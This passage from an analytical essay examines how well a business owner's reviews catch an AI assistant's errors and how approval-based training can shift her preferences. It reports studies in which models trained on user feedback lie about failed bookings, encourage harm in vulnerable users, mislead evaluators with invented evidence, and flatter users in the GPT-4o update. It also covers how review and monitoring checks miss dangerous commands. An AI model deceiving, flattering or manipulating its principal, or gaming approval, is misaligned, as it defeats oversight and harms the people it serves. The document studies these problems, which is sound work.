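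Zhao and colleagues did not measure preference drift, although they present their loop as a direct way to handle it. They compared models before and after retraining but did not follow the same preferences through many cycles. They also did not introduce a known change, such as a new refund policy, to see how many updates the system needed to follow it. The feedback came from 40 trained employees applying a company's policies, so it provides little evidence about a single owner whose wishes change. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the study was short and that workers might tire of giving feedback over a longer period.

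## Do reviewers notice the wrong decisions?

The sample sizes worked out earlier were based on the assumption that the owner notices every wrong decision she sees, a catch rate, d, of 100 per cent. In experiments where people check the work of AI systems, catch rates range from 5 to 82 per cent, depending on how visible and how common the errors are and how long the person has been checking.

### One dangerous command among many

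The lowest figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before running a potentially harmful command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

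Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode, in which a language model checks each risky command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and let through only 6 that testers had refused. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode did equally well throughout.

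In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so the figure alone doesn't show that, but it fits what the testers did. In addition, 62 per cent of users have at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. But when Claude Code presents plans for whole pieces of work, users reject 39 per cent of them.

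Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in manual approval looking bad. The testers also had little reason to care, because the code wasn't theirs and no real project was at risk. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is a difference between groups of people, and Anthropic doesn't report how many were in each group. Evidence from real sessions also counts against manual approval, but it is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode.

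The 89 per cent also has to be read alongside the rate of wrongly blocked actions, because a check that blocked everything would score 100. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

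That weakness matters for preference drift. A stranger can see that deleting a database is dangerous, but whether a cheap ticket is a mistake depends on what the owner wants. An automated check can't be expected to catch 89 per cent of such errors. The testers' 13.6 per cent doesn't apply directly to the small firm either, because at the monthly review the owner isn't in the middle of another task, she can often see how things turned out, and her own money is at stake.

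### Checking finished work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to her situation, because its participants checked finished work at their own pace. Thirty-six participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the supplied checks. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, try their own examples and question the agent before handing the work over.

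Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. After 79 per cent of the failures, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the supplied checks, but often the extra checking could not have revealed the defect. In one task, for example, the program had to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example showed nothing wrong. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and did not recognise the defect.

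Participants' confidence did not help predict whether they had missed a defect, but their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked helped somewhat. The sixteen participants who caught one of their two defects and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on a five-point scale for the one they caught. The ratings didn't help in comparing one person with another. The owner could therefore rate her own thoroughness after each review, and trust a clean result less in a month when her rating is below its usual level.

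Skill in the task also helped. Participants who called themselves beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, though these groups were small, with six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Participants corrected 82 per cent of figures with a wrong digit and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31 per cent when spotting the error required applying the definitions at the bottom of the screen.

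A double booking or a wrong amount is like the wrong digit, because the entry itself shows the mistake. The cheap train ticket is more like the errors of definition. Its date, station and price are all correct, and to see the mistake the owner has to notice that the trip is to a client, who may move the meeting. She may catch 80 per cent of the first kind of error and 30 per cent of the second, so a single figure for d hides a large difference. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 8 per cent of the silent defects in the hardest task and 75 per cent in the easiest.

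### Why people overlook errors

One reason reviewers miss wrong decisions is what psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. The report notes that its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Much of the evidence comes from people with nothing at stake. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Several of the nine used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own line of work. This suggests the owner is less prone to automation bias, because she knows her business and bears the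 consequences of mistakes.

A second problem is that people miss things they seldom find, and her expertise protects her less against it. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched displays for a target. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half the displays contained one and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

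Experts also miss rare targets in their own work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers, and 50 without, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1 per cent of the images the radiologists saw in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30 per cent of the 50 added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a single laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic, so those seven were detectable. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real.

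When targets are rare, people seem to want stronger evidence before they call a doubtful case a target, and they seem to give up searching sooner. Judging a letter to a supplier differs from searching an image, so the effect may not be the same size. But if 2 per cent of the decisions the owner sees are wrong, that is in the range where these studies found problems. By contrast, Beck and colleagues scored their participants on seven figures, four of which were wrong. That high share may be one reason people caught so many.

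If rare errors are also harder to notice in reviews, the owner will catch a smaller share of the assistant's mistakes as it improves. Suppose the error rate falls from 10 to 2 per cent, and her catch rate drops from 70 to 40 per cent because errors have become unusual. The number she finds in 50 reviews falls from 3.5 to 0.4 on average. Mistakes seem to have fallen almost ninefold, when they have actually fallen fivefold.

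Approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, is hard to separate from this. The testers who had seen 50 harmless prompts may have been tired, or they may have learned to expect another harmless one. Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint that expectation matters. When a silent defect came straight after a task with an obvious failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a correct task came between the two, they fixed 1 of 11. This would mean that a single success is enough to make people less careful, but only six people were in the second group, so the result is suggestive at best.

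### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) fear that overseeing AI agents harms people in a way that lasts longer than fatigue. In their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they write that "oversight degrades the overseer". While trying to get a job done, the user also has to judge the agent's steps as an expert, foresee their consequences and keep track of a plan that runs faster than anyone can read. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary.

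Reviewers also get less practice at the underlying work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operators are for the rare occasions when they have to step in. After a year without booking a train, the owner may no longer know what an exchangeable ticket costs, and so won't notice a bad price.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop between approval and training. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train on it. A tired user approves whatever reads well, so training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next review harder to do properly. This can happen without any developer intending it, because it results from using approval as a substitute for careful judgement.

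The paper answers three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their faults. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree in part, but point out that users rarely study explanations closely and that an explanation can increase misplaced trust. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on human preferences depends on the same overseers whose judgement is in question.

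They have experimental support on the second point. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully affect their accuracy. The first objection is stronger. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. Participants recognised more of the defects but didn't check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement, which happened within one session.

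Loss of skill is the least certain part of the argument. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other uses of automation, developers' accounts of their own work, and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. They ran no experiment of their own. Researchers would have to measure the share of wrong decisions the same people catch over months to show that reviewing an agent makes someone a worse reviewer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on the subject either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual.

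### What a low catch rate does to the numbers

A random review finds an error if the decision is wrong, with probability q, and the reviewer notices, with probability d. The product qd therefore takes the place of q in the earlier formula:

P(finding at least one error) = 1 − (1 − qd)^n

If 2 per cent of decisions are wrong (q = 2 per cent) and a reviewer catches 13.6 per cent of those, as the testers did, 50 reviews have about a 13 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong decision, compared with 64 per cent for a perfect reviewer.

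| Catch rate | Where a rate like this occurred | Chance that 50 reviews find an error | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Perfect reviewer | 64% | 149 |
| 70% | Radiologists in normal work | 51% | 213 |
| 40% | Programmers checking finished code | 33% | 373 |
| 13.6% | Testers approving commands | 13% | 1,100 |
| 5% | Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 2,995 |

A review that finds no errors is also weaker evidence when reviewers miss some wrong decisions. If they find no errors in fifty decisions, the upper limit of 5.8 per cent applies to qd, the share of decisions that are wrong and noticed, rather than to q, the true error rate. If reviewers catch 40 per cent of wrong decisions, q could be as high as 14.5 per cent, or about 290 wrong decisions a month.

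Missed errors also make it harder to detect a change. The owner's CUSUM chart subtracts an allowance of 1.8 from the number of errors found in each batch of 50. If the error rate rises to 6 per cent and she catches 40 per cent of the errors, she will find an average of 1.2 per batch. This is below the allowance, so the sum keeps falling back towards zero, and the chart would take more than 100 batches on average to give an alarm. She has to set the allowance from the number of errors she is likely to find, which again requires knowing d.

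If she does know it, she can correct her count. Suppose she finds 2 wrong decisions in 100 and catches 40 per cent of them. The best estimate is

2 / 0.4 = 5 wrong decisions in the 100

This assumes that she never marks an acceptable decision as wrong. If she does so with probability f, the share she marks is qd + (1 − q)f, and solving for q gives

q = (share marked − f) / (d − f)

If she wrongly rejects only 1 per cent of good decisions (f = 1 per cent), the estimate drops from 5 to 2.6 per cent, because one of the two decisions she rejected was probably fine. Showing her the rejected decisions again before she calculates the estimate, as suggested earlier for close calls, would remove many of these false alarms.

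Even after the correction, the sample is too small for a precise estimate. For 2 errors in 100 decisions, the 95 per cent interval is 0.2 to 7.0 per cent, and dividing by 0.4 widens it to 0.6 to 17.6 per cent. The other three wrong decisions also remain unidentified.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The owner can't count the errors she overlooked, but if somebody else hides a known number of errors, she can count how many of those she finds. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use their method routinely for quality control. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that many countries require something similar at airports. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and notifies the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test.

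For the small firm, the software could add four altered decisions to each monthly review of 50. It might show a cheap ticket for a client journey that was booked with an exchangeable one, or repeat a mistake she corrected last year, this time with a different supplier. After five months she would have seen 20 altered decisions. If she caught 8, her estimated catch rate would be 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 19 to 64. The 2 errors she found in 100 decisions would then imply a true total of 3 to 10, even before allowing for sampling error. The range would narrow as she reviewed more planted errors.

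The software must reveal each planted error after she gives her verdict and keep the altered entry out of her real error count, the notes and the reference set, so that the assistant doesn't learn from a decision it never made.

Planting errors probably also makes the reviewer more alert. Adding four planted errors to 50 decisions that contain one real error raises the share of wrong decisions she sees from 2 per cent to 9. The measured detection rate therefore applies to reviews that contain planted errors and is too high for reviews without them. Evans and colleagues added their cases slowly to keep this effect small, but they had nine months and 14 radiologists to spread them across.

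A more serious limit is that people can only plant errors they already know about. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 altered payments, we still don't know whether they would notice a wrongly ignored invitation. And if the owner's wishes have changed but she hasn't put the change into words, nobody can write a test case for it.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Some obvious measures do little. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and letting them search in pairs. Only inserting bursts of common targets with feedback worked. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a chance of a bonus for accuracy, which had no meaningful effect. Money may help if it rewards the right thing. In *Graded prioritisation of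 targets in search*, distributing rewards unequally improved detection of rare targets, but how common the targets were mattered more.

Rejecting a decision should not be more work than accepting it. In half of the cases, Beck and colleagues required participants to correct any figure they marked as wrong, and these participants marked fewer. They missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The owner's review screen has the same weakness if it asks her what exactly was wrong after every rejection. The software could save those questions until she has judged all 50 decisions.

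Asking fewer, larger questions looks promising because users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of single permission requests. These figures don't measure how often users catch errors, though, because a plan has more in it to dislike and users may reject one after thinking of something better. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and present it as a whole, so that the user can judge related actions together. The owner might see all of March's client journeys on one screen and notice that none of the tickets was exchangeable, which is hard to see from a single booking. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of grouped review with planted errors, and it would be worth doing. The software should still draw the groups at random to keep the estimate of the error rate sound.

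Mitchell and colleagues also propose breaks and rotation between tasks. The testers' decline from 17 to 5 per cent is a reason to split the 50 decisions into weekly sessions of 12 or 13, which adds almost no work. Mitchell and colleagues further suggest that people regularly do the work themselves. If the owner books one client journey a month without the assistant, she will keep some sense of prices and of what she cares about.

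Planted errors may improve detection as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among shapes like an L, with a T in one display out of ten. When 50 test displays with feedback were added to 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, without more false alarms. In a later experiment with two different targets, the share found rose from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common, but a target that never appeared among the test displays was no easier to find. In work by Wolfe and colleagues, bursts of targets improved detection but also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity beyond what two screeners achieved.

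Two reviewers who each catch 40 per cent of errors would together catch

1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%

if their mistakes were independent. Often they are not, because a hard case is hard for both. The Anthropic study allows a check of this. Testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, or 15 per cent, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or 5 per cent. Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised its catch rate from 89.0 to just 89.6 per cent. AI reviewers share even more of their errors with one another. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges that was worth about two independent votes. Human experts aren't a safe standard either: in a trial of scientific peer review cited there, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. Becker and colleagues report mixed results for double reading of images. In the small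 firm, an employee who doesn't see the owner's verdicts could catch double bookings and wrong amounts, but would have to guess whether she still wants the cheapest fare.

Automated screening has the largest measured advantage, at least for errors that a stranger would recognise. It can also raise the share of errors among the decisions the owner reviews herself. Suppose 40 of the month's 2,000 decisions are wrong, and a check flags 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the acceptable ones. It flags 130 decisions, of which 32 are wrong. If she reviews 25 of the flagged decisions, she will see about six errors. If she instead reviewed 25 random decisions each month, she would see about one error every two months.

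The other 25 reviews still have to be random, so that she can find mistakes the check misses. Automation bias can affect these reviews too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users of automated systems tend to overlook problems the system doesn't flag, so an owner who sees 25 decisions with a warning and 25 without may hardly read the second group. The software should therefore shuffle all 50 into one list and show her the warnings only after she has given her verdicts.

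## What if the loop changes the principal?

An assistant's error rate can fall because it has learned what its owner wants, or because her preferences have shifted toward what it already does. Suppose the owner of the small firm has always written to her clients herself, and the assistant begins to send them standard letters. In January she rejects most of them at her review. By June she accepts them all, although the wording hasn't changed. She may have found that her clients don't mind and that she enjoys the free time. Or she may have grown tired of objecting, or the assistant may have kept telling her how many hours she saved without mentioning that a client had complained.

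Errors in her monthly sample fall by the same amount either way. Repeating old cases would only rule out momentary inconsistency, since she now gives the same answer every time. CAPTURE, the filter against planted preferences, would probably accept the new preference too, because it really is hers.

### Rewards that can change

The standard model of an AI system that acts over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. The best policy, or way of acting, has the highest expected total score.

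In that model the reward function never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replaced it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind, θ, that the person might be in. A state of mind includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action, a, now affects both the world, s, and the person:

P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

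In a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the same action in the same situation can be worth different amounts to the same person at different times. If no policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach, somebody has to decide which state of mind counts.

In their simplest example, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The same structure fits the owner's letters. Each month the assistant either leaves the letters to her or sends standard ones with a remark about the time saved. She values a month of standard letters at −100 in her original state of mind and at +100 in the changed state. She values a month of writing her own at 0 in both. Standard letters put her in the changed state for the following month, and writing her own puts her back in the original one.

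Suppose the system scores each month by how she feels in that month. If the assistant sends standard letters all year, the total is

−100 + 11 × 100 = 1,000

If the assistant leaves the letters to her, the total is 0. The two policies have equal totals after two months, and from the third month changing her gives the higher total. An assistant that planned only one month ahead would leave the letters to her.

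Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can move from one state of mind to another but not back. If the person's average score after the change can be higher than any policy could achieve without it, a system that maximises the running total and plans far enough ahead will cause the change. The system doesn't need to intend to manipulate anyone, because causing the change is part of getting the highest score.

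We can't tell from the numbers whether the change is bad. The same numbers would fit a case where the assistant persuades the owner to hand over her bookkeeping, and she resists at first but is later grateful. Carroll and colleagues make this point about Bob, noting that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable.

### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose evaluation counts. The third column of the table applies each one to the letters, treating the owner's state of mind in January as her original one.

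| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What happens to the letters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her view in each month | The assistant sends standard ones | Rewards changing her whenever that pays off later |
| Final reward | Her view at the end, applied to the whole year | The assistant sends standard ones | Ignores what she wanted before the change |
| Initial reward | Her view in January, applied to the whole year | She writes them | Locks in her January view, even if she would have revised it |
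| Natural shifts reward | The views she would have had without the assistant | She writes them | Gives up on helping her improve her views |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her view in each month, but the assistant must not alter how her views develop | She writes them | May permit almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Her present view, one step ahead | She writes them | Makes the system less capable and still allows influence that pays at once |
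| Privileged reward | One view that the designers consider correct | Depends on that view | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every view she could reach | She writes them | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is the most permissive. Under it, even an assistant that planned only one month ahead would send the standard letters, because she would judge them in the state of mind they had produced.

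Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is the most cautious. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every state of mind the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the method picks one for which no alternative is better according to one state of mind without being worse according to another. Standard letters fail because they are a loss according to the owner's original view. Correcting the spelling in her own letters would pass if she valued it in both states.

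Under simplifying assumptions, common training methods resemble the objectives at the top of the table. Recommender systems that maximise clicks use real-time reward, since people click on what they want at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is close to final reward, because people judge an output after it has affected them. Initial reward corresponds to fitting a reward model once and then training a system against it over long interactions.

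Initial reward gives the system no credit for satisfying new wishes, but it can still encourage the system to influence the owner. If she already prefers standard letters when the developers fit the model, the best policy under this reward is to maintain that preference, and to restore it if she ever returns to her original view. Retraining the model regularly may not help, because she will express the same preference each time if the system keeps her in the same state of mind. A monthly review has the same problem, since her latest verdicts reflect a state of mind that the assistant has helped to produce.

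Optimizing for initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it is meant to protect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. The policy that best serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

No planning horizon is safe. A short one rules out influence that takes many steps, but it also leaves long-term harm out of the system's planning. For example, clickbait raises a user's reward at first but later damages their trust. A system that looks only one step ahead chooses it, though one that looks further ahead may not.

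Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. Designers can restrict a system to actions that are good according to every relevant view, and risk that it does hardly anything. Or they can make contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable, and risk harmful influence if they are wrong. The analysis rests on toy examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. It also assumes that designers know every state of mind the person could reach and what leads to it, so the problem is harder in practice.

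### What training on approval produced in 2024

Two 2024 experiments on models that are now old tested what happens when developers train a system to win people's approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

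In one setting, a user asked for a booking, but the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In other cases it questioned whether the user should travel at all, or kept asking for details as if there had been no error. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

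Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users reward good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and gave it only to them, while behaving properly with the rest. At first the susceptible users' profiles implied that they were gullible, but the effect persisted without that cue.

The remedies tested worked poorly. Adding safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the model's results on standard safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations before training stopped the lies about successful bookings in the booking setting, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what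 they want to hear) often showed little change after training on user feedback.

The experiment is better evidence about training than about people. Williams and colleagues picked situations where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward it, so no real person changed their mind. Still, the result for the 2 per cent matters to the owner of the small firm. If a vendor trains on ratings from all its customers and she belongs to a susceptible minority, the vendor's average results may look fine while her assistant misleads her. Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally has no information about the paid annotators who judge its outputs, so it can't target their individual weaknesses, whereas a personal assistant has months of notes on its principal.

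The other experiment used real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, hired 35 people to check answers to questions about long texts and 10 students to check computer programs. Evaluators had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and earned more when they judged correctly. They assessed outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, without knowing which was which.

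| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model fitted to judgements on the same kind of task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model fitted to general user preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

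Correctness barely improved in any of the three. On the questions, the trained models learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and consistent arguments. Their programs contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for and were harder to read.

The last column is relevant to the catch rate, d. In the first row, evaluators caught 59 per cent of wrong answers before the training and 35 per cent after it. If the owner's catch rate fell by that much, and 4 per cent of decisions were wrong throughout, she would mark an average of 0.7 errors in 50 reviews, down from 1.2. Her records would show about two fifths fewer errors, although the assistant was making as many as before. A catch rate measured with planted errors before such an update would no longer be valid. The result also supports Mitchell and colleagues' worry that training on approval makes later reviews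 harder.

The study's conditions made the effect more likely. Evaluators had only three minutes to check an answer against a text of about 5,000 tokens (roughly word-sized pieces). For the programs, the reward depended on only two easy tests, so nothing encouraged the model to get the harder cases right. Wen and colleagues chose that reward because their evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests themselves. An owner who glances at a letter for ten seconds applies a similarly weak check.

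### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year later, a similar problem appeared in a product with hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

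The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also says that such ratings can favour more agreeable replies, and that in some cases the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse. This was the company's own early assessment, published without figures, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

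The release decision is more instructive for a review loop. Automated tests of the new version looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' unease and released the update. It now calls this the wrong decision and has promised to block releases over such concerns even when the figures look good.

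In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how users' interactions evolve. A monthly verdict on a single letter is also short-term feedback. The owner can approve each reply that agrees with her and still regret, after a year, that the assistant never disagreed.

How far this danger applies to her depends on how her assistant learns. If it only stores her corrections as notes, that process doesn't favour whatever pleases her. But the vendor may have trained the underlying model on users' ratings, and she can't test for this herself. Williams and colleagues note that reliable detection requires checking outputs on the kind of cases used in training, which only the developer has.

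### Influence without any training

None of these cases establishes that an AI system permanently changed what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews older evidence that technology and choices can shape people. In one experiment, Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw, and the emotions they expressed in their own posts shifted. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. Neither experiment measured preferences about how an assistant should act.

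A finding closer to a review loop is that people often value an option more after choosing it. According to Kanwal and Tran, this happens most when the original preference was weak or uncertain. Approving a standard letter could therefore make the owner like such letters slightly more, even if nobody trains the assistant on her approval. The effect is probably stronger for the tone of a letter than for the terms of a contract. Kanwal and Tran also cite research in which the way people are asked affects the preference they express. Reviews are bound to influence the owner at some point, so she needs a way to decide which changes in herself to accept.

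### The case for the present self

If the loop changes what the principal wants, the assistant should presumably follow her present wishes. She lives with the results, and it would be intolerable for an assistant to overrule her in favor of opinions she used to hold.

Corrigibility provides another argument. A corrigible agent supports its principal's efforts to correct it. This seems to require that new instructions replace old ones, though the reason is not obvious. The present self usually knows more than the past self, but people also forget things. If knowledge decided the matter, the future self would have an even better claim, and the assistant could refuse today's request because the principal may know better next year.

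A better reason to let later instructions win is that the owner couldn't otherwise correct the assistant. If the assistant gave equal weight to every instruction it had ever received, her old requests would outweigh her new ones, as they do in a plain average of verdicts. If her first instruction always took priority, she could never change it. A later instruction must therefore win eventually, but it doesn't have to win at once. She could still correct an assistant that waited two days before acting on a surprising change, but not one that waited ten years.

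This argument covers her power to give instructions, but not how she decides what to ask for. An assistant can obey every new instruction and still have influenced those decisions.

### Promises to a later self

Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her first request deserves serious weight because she foresaw the second and said how the assistant should respond.

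Kanwal and Tran summarise research on such reversals. People plan to wait for the larger of two rewards while both are far off, then take the smaller one when it comes within reach, even if they have learned nothing in between. An earlier wish has a further advantage if the person recorded it before using the assistant, since the assistant cannot have influenced it.

But the earlier self didn't know what would happen later. Alice may have recovered from the illness that prompted her request. Derek's case shows how badly things can go when a system pursues an old ambition without regard to the person who now has to live with it. And an instruction never to accept another correction would take away the principal's power to correct the assistant, which is what makes it safe to use.

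A delay before rule changes take effect protects the owner from sudden pressure while still letting her change her mind. In January, she could tell her assistant not to accept client meetings on Sundays, and add that any change to this rule takes effect after three days. If a client pressed her on a Saturday evening to meet the next day, the rule would still apply, while a considered change of policy would wait only until midweek. The delay does little against gradual drift, because a view that formed over five months will easily survive three days.

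She could also say in advance which kinds of influence she welcomes. For example, she might be glad if the assistant changed her mind about suppliers and prices, but not about how she treats clients. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express a person's preferences about their own future preferences. In a review loop, she can state such a preference in one written sentence and use it to decide which changes to examine closely.

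### Acting for a better-informed self

An assistant could instead do what the owner would want if she knew more and thought further ahead. Political theorists distinguish a delegate, who votes as the constituents would, from a trustee, who votes for what he or she believes is best for them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles using four language models and 100 invented American voters.

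As a delegate, the model predicted how a voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it scored the effects of a yes and a no on that voter. In one version of the method, it gave each option a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods. The software then added up the scores:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

where α is the weight on the future. Suppose a yes scores 30 in the first period, 50 in the second and 60 in the other four, and a no scores 50 throughout. With α at 1, yes wins by 320 to 300. With α at 0.5, no wins by 98 to 83. The judgement about the voter's true interests therefore depends on the scores, which the model supplies, and on α, which the designers choose.

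On contested issues such as immigration, the trustee votes moved towards the position the model took when it had no voter to represent.

| Model | Delegate votes that match the model's own position | Trustee votes that match it, with most weight on the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for more immigration rose from 59 per cent in the delegate role to 92 per cent in the trustee role. The shift was largest for Republican and low-income profiles. On five topics where experts largely agree, including vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food, trustee votes moved closer to the experts' views. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for instance, rose from 75 to nearly 100 per cent.

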